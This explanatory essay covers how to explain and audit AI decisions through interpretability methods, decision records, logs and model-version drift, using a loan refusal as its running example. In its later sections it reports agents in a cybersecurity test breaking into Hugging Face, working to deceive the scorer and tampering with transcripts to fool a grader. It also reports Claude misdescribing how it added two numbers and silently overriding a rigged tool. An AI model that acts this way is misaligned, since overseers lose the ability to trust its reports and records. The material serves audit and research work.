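Claude 3.5 Haiku uses parallel routes even for simple sums. Ameisen and colleagues traced how it answers 36 + 59.

One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 feed into features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feed into "the sum is near 92". The other route finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

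The researchers then suppressed some of these features in the model:

| Features suppressed | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| A number ends in 6 | 98 |
| A number ends in 9 | 91 |
| The table entry for 6 + 9 | Spread over a range of about 5 |

The 8 in the second row is the last digit of 9 + 9. But the same reasoning predicts 92 in the third row, since 6 + 6 = 12, so Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact digits. The evidence that the two routes are separate is stronger. Suppressing the last-digit features left the size estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the size features did not affect the last-digit route.

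The table entry for 6 + 9 was also active when the prompt did not ask for a sum. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model can predict that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. A label that correctly predicts what happens in a new case is more credible than one that fits only the case it was based on.

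Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer it had given in that conversation and found the same features as before. The last digit does come from 6 + 9, as the model said, but the routes they traced contain no carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a different process. The reply describes a correct way to add the numbers, so checking only the arithmetic would reveal no error.

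### How often tracing works, and what it costs

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trained researcher can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, but testing it takes longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. A loan application with bank statements could run to thousands of words.

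The method also takes the model's attention to earlier words as given, so a graph could show that information about the missed payment reached the answer, but not why the model attended to that line of the file. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss an important computation, so a lender whose graph shows no trace of religion has only weak evidence that religion played no part in a refusal.

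Later work has reduced some of the labour. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and description of features, which researchers had done by hand, and tests this on questions about state capitals, where the expected route is already known. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes graphs that cover whole turns of a conversation. In one test, the researchers wrote a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and eight questions that each called for one of those instructions. For every question, the relevant paragraph received a larger share of the attribution than it did for a neutral question. A lender might use such a graph to find which paragraph of its lending policy led to a refusal. It could then test that finding directly by deleting the paragraph and running the application again.

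### Turning internal states into text

Another approach produces a description that anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Their joint score is

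1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method has helped explain why Claude Opus 4.6, acting as an agent, gave an answer that differed from its tool's output. Researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem using a software tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends in 91" outcompeting those for "ends in 92".

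But the texts also contain many false claims, including invented quotations from the prompt. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction score doesn't rule these out. A sentence can be enough to identify an activation and still misdescribe it. Suppose a clerk always files refusals for missed payments under "heavy debts". A colleague who knows the habit will find the right file even though the label is false.

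Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran small artificial tests where the true content was known and found this kind of private code in all five runs of standard training. Dingeto also replaced 1,517 specific claims in texts about a real model with false ones, one at a time. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of these claims. The test misses many real dependencies, so the true share is probably higher, but the score mostly reflected the general subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report some contrary evidence. Paraphrasing their texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests little hidden code, and deleting true claims lowered it more than deleting false ones.

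More training can improve the texts in some ways and worsen them in others. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training made the texts more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details, and proposes a different training signal that reduces this problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that long training can make the texts worse at some auditing tasks. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions often reflected the verbaliser's knowledge of the world more than the target model's. A text that attributes a refusal to the missed payment could therefore be another guess from outside the target model.

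Intervention is again a better test, though it can show that an internal state affects a decision without showing that the state has been described correctly. In one experiment, a system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the text describing the model's internal state, changing "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's state made odd answers much more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the state to the choice, but not that it shows a "belief" about rewards, because a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, would respond to the edit in the same way.

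Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) accordingly advises people to read the texts for general themes and to corroborate them by other methods.

### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models instead of black boxes where the stakes are high. According to Leonelli's *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), Rudin objects that post hoc explanations are unstable, often unfaithful, and offer no formal guarantee of accountability. Rudin also argued that an explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace the model. Version 1 is the kind of model Rudin recommends, because the formula that produced the refusal also explains it.

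Rudin argued that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on tables of meaningful facts, contrary to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Leonelli objects that language models have since removed the option of a readable model in many fields, because nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. That is true where a decision depends on letters or medical notes, which a short formula can't process. A lender that needs only a few facts from a form can still choose a readable model, and Leonelli's objection gives it no reason to prefer a black box.

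Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, tried to make a language model itself more readable. Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters and learns by restoring words that the training process has hidden. Just before the output, it has a layer of named concepts, taken from a library of more than 33,000 that the researchers built by labelling documents automatically. The score for a possible output word y is then an exact sum:

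score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the residual, which no named concept explains.

Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that were trained with about 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training, so Madsen and colleagues also trained models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

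They define an "inherently interpretable" model by five conditions:

- The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Their contributions predict what happens when someone changes them.
- Those changes stay within conditions the model met in training.
- The concepts' names describe them correctly.
- The named concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the model reports the rest.

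The sum ensures the first two for the concept layer. The last two depend on measurement, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training texts similar to its output, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those texts caused the output.

Leonelli proposes a design called Glassbox, which uses a language model but does not let it make the decision. Experts first draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities linking them. A language model reads the documents and proposes values for the variables. The network checks that the values are consistent, sends doubtful ones back, and computes the probabilities that determine the result. Another language model puts the result into words. An applicant could then dispute a particular value or link.

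Leonelli describes the step from text to probabilities as unsolved. For example, suppose one applicant in ten has missed a payment, and the language model reads a confusing bank statement and gives 80% confidence that this applicant missed one. If the network uses this as the final probability, the answer is 80%. If it uses it as evidence that favours a missed payment by four to one, the odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, and the probability is only about 31%. The result may therefore depend on which reading the designers chose.

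### Whether the readable part decides

A system can contain a readable part that has little effect on its decisions. Suppose a model like Steerling-8B scores "refuse" 2.0 points above "approve", with "missed payment" contributing 0.3, "no steady income" 0.2 and the residual 1.5. These invented figures would satisfy the formula exactly. Removing both concepts would still leave a margin of 1.5 and the same refusal, so a letter that named only those concepts would be a rationalisation. The explanation has to include the residual, and if the residual is large enough to decide the case, the lender doesn't have an adequate explanation.

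A concept's name can also be incomplete, even when the concept's contribution is numerically correct and changing it has the predicted effect. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. A concept called "unreliable payer" could likewise carry information about religion. The concept layer also holds only about 4% of the parameters, so most of the computation that activates a concept happens elsewhere. Hiding parts of the application can show which of them mattered. Steerling-8B suits this test because it learned from texts with hidden words.

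In Glassbox, the readable network makes the decision, but only from the values the language model gives it. If the language model more readily reports a missed payment when applicants belong to one religion, the network will produce an unfair result even though it computes correctly. Its trace would show "missed payment" but not religion. The applicant could dispute that value, which is an advantage, but finding the pattern would still require running altered applications through the language model.

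Even a faithful account may describe an arbitrary choice of model, since another equally accurate model might have approved the applicant. Madsen and colleagues respond by using the same concept library and the same form of sum for every model their training can produce. This lets people compare two models in the same terms, but the contributions may still differ between them. Tracing has a similar problem, because the units it finds may depend on how the researchers trained the replacement model. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders, a related tool, produced different sets of features from different random starting points.

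The lender therefore still has to explain why it chose its model. Under Leonelli's design, identifiable people are at least responsible for answering this question, since experts choose the variables and links, and any change needs authorisation. A second group of experts might draw a different network that fits past loans equally well, and the applicant could ask the first group to defend its choice.

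## The record of a single decision

Suppose the lender keeps a log, and its line for the refused applicant reads "s = 0, m = 1, refused". The line may be accurate, but it doesn't explain the decision, because Version 1, a knockout rule or a hurried underwriter could each have produced the refusal. It also doesn't show the refusal's scope, such as whether the applicant may apply again next month.

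Jankov and Piernot write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies using an AI service often log its inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped a particular result. Several firms may each hold part of that evidence, and the firm that has to explain the decision may not be one of them.

Brandes says the missing part is the step between the evidence and the result: who applied which rule, to what material and within what limits. Without it, later readers tend to take a result to mean more than it did. They read a dataset label marked "accepted" as true, and an image marked "released" as cleared for any use. Another lender might read "refused" as "unlikely to repay", although version 1 does not calculate the probability of repayment.

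### Recording the whole process

An earlier proposal covers much more than single decisions. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that organisations should make automated decisions "reviewable" by keeping records of the whole process, from commissioning a system and building its model to making decisions and investigating their effects. They adapted the idea from English administrative law, in which courts review how public bodies reach decisions, and think a similarly broad approach would help in the private sector. For example, if the lender had bought version 1 to screen credit-card applications and then used it for mortgages, these records could reveal that, but an explanation of the formula would not.

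Sometimes this information is missing only because nobody thought to record it, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". Recording everything would not solve the problem, because a mass of detail can hide what matters. A partial record can also mislead reviewers about where the fault lies. Cobbe and colleagues would therefore choose what to record according to who will review it and why. They left the format of the records to later work, and in November 2026 Brandes proposed a format for single decisions.

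### Four uses and ten questions

Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if what it contains about the decision is true, and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things:

- explain why the decision-maker reached this result;
- bound the result, which means telling what people may and may not rely on it for;
- re-derive it, or see exactly why nobody can;
- challenge it.

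Brandes derives ten questions from these uses and defends each with a removal test. The test is to imagine a record that answers only the other nine questions and see which use fails. The table applies the test to the loan refusal.

| Question | Uses that need it | What goes wrong without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who? | explain, re-derive, challenge | Readers can't tell whether the applicant wanted this loan or a higher limit on an old one. |
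| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | explain, bound | Readers can't tell why anyone had to decide, or how firm the result is. |
| 3. On what material did the decision rest? | explain, re-derive, challenge | Nobody can find a false entry. |
| 4. Who or what decided? | explain, challenge | The applicant can't object that the decision-maker had no authority. |
| 5. Under which rule, and applied how? | explain, re-derive, challenge | Nothing connects the facts with a refusal. |
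| 6. What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | all four | The applicant can't tell whether to apply again. |
| 7. What does the result not establish? | bound | Another lender may treat the refusal as proof of a bad risk. |
| 8. What must stay true for the result to hold? | bound, challenge | Nobody notices when the refusal has lost its basis. |
| 9. Can anyone re-derive the decision, and what can't they repeat? | re-derive | Readers may mistake an underwriter's judgement for a calculation. |
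| 10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | challenge | The applicant has evidence but nowhere to send it. |

The removal test supports the claim that each of the ten questions is necessary for these four uses. It doesn't prove that the ten are enough, and Brandes accepts that other lists are possible. Brandes had already designed a data format and wrote the questions with it in mind, so the fit between the two isn't evidence for either.

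The second question limits when a record is worth writing. If nothing was unsettled, an ordinary log is enough. Version 1 can still leave things unsettled, even though anyone can work out the score, because the entries in the file may be wrong and the applicant may dispute the rule the lender chose. Brandes treats a similar case, a fixed rule that flags important changes in a registry of clinical trials, as unsettled partly because people can dispute the choice of rule.

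### The loan refusal as a record

With some invented details, a record of the refusal could answer the ten questions as follows:

1. On 3 March, in application 107, the applicant asserted that they qualified for a loan.
2. The lender had not verified the two entries in the file, and the applicant may dispute the lender's choice of rule.
3. The application form shows no steady income (s = 0). A credit bureau's report, which the lender saved at 10:02 that day, shows a missed payment last November (m = 1).
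4. The lender's scoring system decided, on authority from the head of lending. No employee reviewed the case.
5. Version 1 calculates s × (1 − m), and the lender approves a score of 0.5 or more. Here the score is 0 × (1 − 1) = 0. Either entry alone was enough for a refusal.
6. The lender refused application 107. The refusal has no effect on later applications.
7. The refusal does not establish that the applicant would fail to repay, or that other lenders should refuse.
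8. The refusal depends on version 1 having been in force on 3 March, and on at least one of the two entries being correct.
9. Anyone with version 1 can repeat the calculation from the two entries. It involved no human judgement.
10. Until 2 April, the applicant can write to the lender's review desk to argue that the entries are wrong, that the lender used the wrong version, or that the rule ignores relevant evidence. Correcting only one entry will not change the result.

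The eighth answer is easy to get wrong. If the record showed the refusal as depending on both entries being correct, the applicant might correct one and expect an approval.

The fifth answer would be much harder to give if the lender used a language model. The lender could record the policy it put in the prompt, but it wouldn't know whether the model had followed it. Brandes's format therefore treats a model's output as evidence, and separately records who adopted it and under which rule. The lender could truthfully write that the model recommended a refusal and that an underwriter accepted the recommendation under section 4 of the policy. That record would not explain why the model recommended a refusal, and if the underwriter accepts every recommendation, it would explain very little about the decision.

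### Conformance, adequacy, fidelity and merits

A record can be good in one respect and bad in another, so Brandes separates four properties:

- **Conformance** is what a program can check without understanding the rule, such as whether the required fields have content and whether the dates are consistent.
- **Adequacy** means that the answers are specific enough for the four uses. A reader has to judge this.
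- **Fidelity** means that the record is true: the lender did consider this evidence and did apply this rule.
- **Merits** concern whether the decision was right.

A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity. Conforming to a format helps but guarantees little. The validator for Brandes's earlier format accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Brandes also deliberately damaged records in 164 ways. The validator rejected the 51 that lacked a required property and accepted the other 113. Brandes chose the kinds of damage, so these counts are not error rates for real records.

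Stricter automatic checks caught all of that damage, but they still passed the format's five example records, which Brandes judged inadequate. The record of a label dispute and the record of a decision to admit a piece of software had the same stock text about how to bring a challenge. An instruction such as "Contact the responsible reviewer" fills the field but doesn't identify the reviewer.

A sufficient record may also document a wrong decision. In one invented example, a system is meant to flag changes made to a clinical trial after enrolment begins. It flags a change made before the trial started, and the record accurately gives the rule and both dates. The record passes every automatic check, but a reader who applied the rule to the dates would find the mistake.

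### A test on public statements of reasons

Brandes then tried the ten questions on a format that others had designed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts. Platforms also submit their statements, without personal data, to a public database whose format has 35 fields.

| How far the database format answers | Questions |
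|---|---|
| In full | the material (3), the decision-maker (4), the rule (5), the result and its reach (6) |
| In part | the assertion (1), what the result does not establish (7) |
| Not at all | why the matter was unsettled (2), what the result depends on (8), whether anyone can re-derive it (9), how to challenge it (10) |

The last gap is only in the public database, which has no field for how to seek redress. The law still requires platforms to give the affected user that information. Brandes did not examine the statements that users received.

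Platforms don't always give a reason, even when there is a field for one. Brandes drew 25 real statements from 25 platforms, and in 18 of them no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Most of the 18 repeated the general ground, described the procedure or named no rule. One platform put the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. In one of the better statements, the platform named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use.

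This is a small study by one author, who also designed the questions. A language model coded the statements and the author checked the coding, but no one else repeated the work. Under a stricter reading of what counts as a reason, the figure rises from 18 to 24. The database held more than 4.7 billion statements, and 23 of the 25 studied came from a single day. The study shows that platforms can complete the form without giving a reason, but not how often they do. In the study's favour, Brandes had predicted in writing that most statements would answer this question in full.

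### Telling a true record from a false one

None of these checks can show whether a platform told the truth. Brandes showed this with a record of how an adjudicator settled a disputed label. A falsified version hid a dissenting vote and described the decision as unanimous. It passed every automatic check, and a reader would have found it as usable as the true one.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a general version of this result for claims about agents, and the argument also works for the loan. Consider two possible histories:

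- Version 1 scored application 107 and refused it, and the system wrote the record.
- An underwriter refused the application because it was nearly closing time, and then typed in exactly the same record.

A check that uses only the record must return the same verdict in both cases. "True" would be wrong about the underwriter and "false" would be wrong about the system, so a check that is never wrong must return "undecidable". Running version 1 again does not help, because it would refuse the application either way.

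Digital signatures and hash chains, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, can reveal that someone changed a log entry later, but not that an entry was false from the start or left out. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain over the log that an agent's software kept about itself flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

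Better evidence comes from someone the record's author doesn't control. Suppose another company hosts version 1 and keeps its own complete log of every run. If that log contains no run for application 107, the lender's record is false. If it contains one, the record becomes more credible, although the underwriter could have run the model and ignored the result. The applicant's payslips might prove that s should have been 1, but the record could still be a true account of a decision that relied on a wrong file.

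Zhao's proof assumes that the outside source is accurate and that the audited party can't alter it. If the source and the audited party are two departments of the same lender, the proof may satisfy an internal auditor, but not an applicant who distrusts the lender as a whole.

People sometimes have reasons to tamper with records. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 called the changes positive. But 23 of the 100 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues who changed information in bulk so that it met their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit. This is one person's account, and the researchers otherwise mention falsification only as something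 people may do, so the survey is evidence that tampering happens but not of how common it is.

### When an agent decides in many steps

An AI agent may search files, call other software and query several models before it reaches a result, and it may write the only record of what it did. Zhao gives the hypothetical example of a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one such email in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires a separate server to issue a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, and that server's complete log contains no such permission.

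The mail system's log confirms that the email went out, so this one message disproves the claim. To prove the claim, the firm would have to match every outgoing email covered by the policy with a permission. Even then, the permissions would not show what the people who gave them had understood.

A complete list of steps still may not reveal which one determined the result. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates this with an artificial agent whose workings are fully known. It takes four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1:

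- Steps 1 and 3 have no influence on the result.
- Step 2 retrieves a value.
- Step 4 is a tool call that copies the retrieved value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise.

The result is the average of steps 2 and 4. In one run both produced 1, so the result was 1.

To measure a step's effect, Mahale redoes it at random and calculates how much the result changes on average. The measured effect depends on what happens to the later steps. They can all run with new random draws, or they can keep the draws from the original run, so that they change only if their input changes.

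| Step | Effect if later steps run afresh | Effect if later steps keep their random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No influence | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3. No influence | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When later steps are rerun with new random draws, step 1 seems to matter as much as the retrieval, because redoing step 1 also redoes the retrieval. Keeping the original draws removes this error but can introduce another. One time in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value. In such a run, changing the retrieval from 1 to 0 changes the tool call from 0 to 1, so the result stays at 0.5. The retrieval's measured effect is 0, even though it supplies half of the result. Finding no effect therefore doesn't show that a step was irrelevant.

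Investigators may also mean different things by "the cause". Mahale compared two rules for identifying it on 60 runs of this agent. One, which looks for the point at which the outcome became fixed, picked the tool call every time. The other, which looks for the step whose own output made the most difference, picked the retrieval in 52 runs. A company that blames one step needs to say which meaning of "cause" it is using.

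Experiments like these require more than an ordinary log. Mahale's list of 12 requirements includes the order of the steps, the input and output of each, the state of any outside database when the agent read it, and the source of every random draw. Designers can record the source of randomness with no extra overhead if they plan for it, but nobody can recover it afterwards. Even a model set to avoid randomness may give different answers to the same prompt. In a test that Mahale cites, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers. Some steps, such as sending a payment, are unsafe to repeat.

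Mahale designed an experiment to test whether companies' current records show which steps mattered, but had no live system to run it on. The specification is therefore a reasoned proposal that is untested in practice.

### Inferring motive from records

After a serious incident, investigators may also want to know what an agent was trying to achieve. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

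Several kinds of evidence supported this. Many agents had written that their tasks were impossible, in which case stolen answers would have been of little use. Before the break-in, the group had mostly worked on ways to deceive the scorer. Comparing what many agents wrote with what they did gives better evidence than one agent's explanation of its own behaviour.

But the agents had also altered passages in about 7% of the transcripts. They wrongly believed that a grader would read the transcripts, so they looked for ways to tamper with them. The alterations METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR warns that sufficiently successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

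METR checked for gaps by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is the kind of comparison Zhao recommends, although the same agents had produced both sets of records. There was far too much text for people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to other AI agents. These made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, which may have made its motives look more innocent than they were.

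### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it. For the uses listed in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These uses include credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. For the products covered by Annex I, Zhao gives 2 August 2028. The Act's separate right to an explanation already applies, so people can ask for explanations before the Act requires the logs that could support them.

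The duty also leaves the contents of logs mostly open. Logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use, but Mahale points out that Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, and none for credit scoring. The European Commission has requested a technical standard on logging, but the request only refers back to Article 12. A company could log enough to monitor its system and still be unable to tell which retrieval or tool call determined a disputed decision.

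Companies must keep the logs under their control for at least six months and the system's technical documentation for ten years. Financial institutions keep their logs under existing financial rules instead. In other fields, such as hiring, a company may no longer have the log of a person's case when they dispute the decision a year later, even though it still has a description of the system.

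## Test results and model versions as part of an explanation

Even a complete and truthful record of the refusal would not show how often similar refusals are wrong. To find out, the lender has to run the model on other cases with known outcomes. An evaluation record contains the results of testing a named model version on identified cases.

Suppose the lender finds 200 past borrowers who, like our applicant, had no steady income and a missed payment when they applied. Loan officers approved them before the lender had a model, so the lender knows whether they repaid. Version 1 would have refused all 200. Thirty of them repaid, so 15% of these refusals would have been wrong. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 21%.

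That interval allows only for chance. The loan officers presumably approved the more promising applicants among those with the same two facts, so the 200 may have been better risks than the people version 1 refuses today. The lender can't easily check, because it never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

The applicant can use the test to judge roughly how far to trust the refusal. A lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment has good grounds to refuse a group in which 15% repay, even though it will be wrong about some of them. But the test doesn't explain the refusal. The one-fact model, which approves people with exactly one fact in their favour, would also have refused all 200 and made the same 30 mistakes, as would a model that refuses everybody.

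### Tests that change the cited fact

Test results can support an explanation if the tests vary the fact that the explanation cites. The lender could edit the 200 files and run them again:

| Change to the files | Refused by version 1 | Refused by the one-fact model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| Add a steady income | 200 | 0 |
| Remove the missed payment | 200 | 0 |
| Make both changes | 0 | 200 |

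The results for version 1 support the explanation that either fact was enough for a refusal. Testing one file would have been sufficient, because version 1 reads only two facts and those are the same in all 200 files. A language model that reads letters and bank statements might respond differently to each file. If adding a steady income reversed 60 of its 200 refusals, income would clearly affect that model's decisions in general, but the lender would still have to edit our applicant's own file to learn whether it affected this one.

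A language model may also change its answer by chance. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests models on matched cases in hiring, lending and triage, therefore sends identical cases more than once to measure this variation. It ran each lending case three times on its main model.

### Why one average is not enough

Suppose the 200 cases belonged to a larger test of 2,000, in which version 1 made 100 mistakes. The lender could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, although the error rate for people like our applicant is three times the average.

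*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. In another case, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at breast cancer screening, yet it missed several cancers that all six had found.

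An average for a smaller group can also hide differences. Suppose 40 of the 200 borrowers had missed a payment because their bank lost a transfer, and 24 of these 40 repaid, compared with only 6 of the other 160. An applicant whose bank made the same mistake could use these results to ask for a review, but would need case-by-case results to find the pattern. Results for small groups are imprecise, with an interval of about 45% to 74% for 24 out of 40, and anyone who tries enough groupings will find a striking one by luck. Burnell and colleagues advise choosing the important features in advance where possible and allowing for the number of comparisons.

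They also recommend publishing the result for every test case, and cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Three years later, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) still argued that this should become the norm. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a shared format for such data, which stores each case's question, the reference answer, how the software extracted the model's answer, and the score.

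### What a usable record names

For the lender's test, a usable evaluation record would name:

- the 200 cases and how the lender selected them;
- version 1's output for each case;
- the grading rule, such as "a refusal is wrong if the borrower repaid in full";
- the exact version, including the threshold and the code that derives s and m from the files;
- any adjustable settings, such as a language model's temperature;
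- the date of the test;
- the person or company that ran it.

The grading rule can change the result greatly. If 20 of the 30 borrowers repaid late, and the lender counts only punctual repayment as success, the error rate falls from 15% to 5%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, found a similar effect when they audited their own security filter, which could allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, the filter wrongly flagged 11.70% of harmless texts if referrals counted as flags, but 1.51% if only blocks did.

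Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also found that their published description did not identify the software that had run. The rules inside the full system differed from those in the rule engine they had tested separately, and the first draft of their paper had reported the rule engine's results as the whole system's. They could discover this only because they had kept the result for each case.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reproduces a more precise record. The company Writer tested the model Kimi-K2-Thinking on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The record identifies the copy of the model tested, the version of the testing software (0.3.0), and the copy of the questions. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses the term "snapshot binding" for an evaluation document that names a fixed model version that others can query. Outsiders can then repeat the test, but only while the provider keeps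 that version running.

### The same refusal from a new version

Suppose the lender later introduces version 2, which drops the missed-payment rule:

score(s, m) = s

Version 2 approves anyone with a steady income. Our applicant now complains about the earlier refusal, and an analyst runs the current model on the saved file. The score is 0 and the model refuses the loan again, so the analyst may think the check has succeeded. The SHAP values, which divide the gap between the applicant's score and the average, reveal that the reasons have changed. They use all four combinations as the background, as before:

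| Version | Result | Steady income | Missed payment | Smallest change that brings approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuse | −1/8 | −1/8 | both facts |
| 2 | refuse | −1/2 | 0 | steady income |

The analyst would conclude from version 2 that the missed payment played no part. That is true of version 2 but not of the decision the applicant is complaining about.

The analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the result. With an applicant who had a steady income and a missed payment, the analyst would notice a mismatch, because version 2 would approve the file. The 200-case test doesn't reveal the mistake either, since version 2 refuses the same 200 people and makes the same 30 mistakes. But if the analyst adds a steady income to those files, version 1 still refuses all 200 and version 2 approves them all.

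Version 2 does matter for recourse because any new application will go to it, so the applicant should know that a steady income is now enough. But to contest the old refusal, the applicant needs the reasons from version 1. A careful reply would include both explanations and make clear which version each describes.

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, describes an experiment on credit data from the scoring company FICO in which a routine model update also changed the result. The update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the threshold. An auditor who had only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal, and the new model's explanation didn't account for it.

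### How much hosted models change

A lender that owns version 1 can keep a copy, but one that rents a language model depends on the provider to keep the old version available. *Auditing a Moving Target* tested how this dependence affects a fairness audit. In September 2025, four models decided how much to invest in a startup, with the same pitch each time but different founder names and universities. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the first test.

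The fourth model was still available under the same dated name. It received the same prompts, but the extra money it gave founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua had shrunk to about four-fifths of its earlier size. The new models from the same providers also favoured these founders, though by different amounts. The original audit was therefore still right about the direction of the bias, but its figures were out of date. It remains uncertain why the fourth model's results changed, partly because the 2025 test did not log which model had actually answered.

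Replacing a model with its successor can have a larger effect. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* compared an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus on 183 randomly chosen research papers and found that the share accepted was 52 percentage points lower with the later version. For two versions of Google's Gemini, the share fell by 53 points on 60 papers. Repeating the test with an unchanged version on a sample of 24 papers switched at most five between accept and reject, so chance can't explain falls of this size.

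The later Opus version also gave different reasons. After the researcher reworded the reviews in neutral language, the later version's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the earlier version's. Another model that scored only the written critiques also preferred the earlier version's papers, which suggests that much of the change came from the content of the critiques and not just from a stricter final score.

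If a new version were merely stricter, a company could compensate by lowering its threshold. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that no overall adjustment can help when the ranking of cases has changed. The two Opus versions' rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 or 0.94 for two runs of the same version. A new threshold would therefore restore the number of acceptances but not all of the original decisions.

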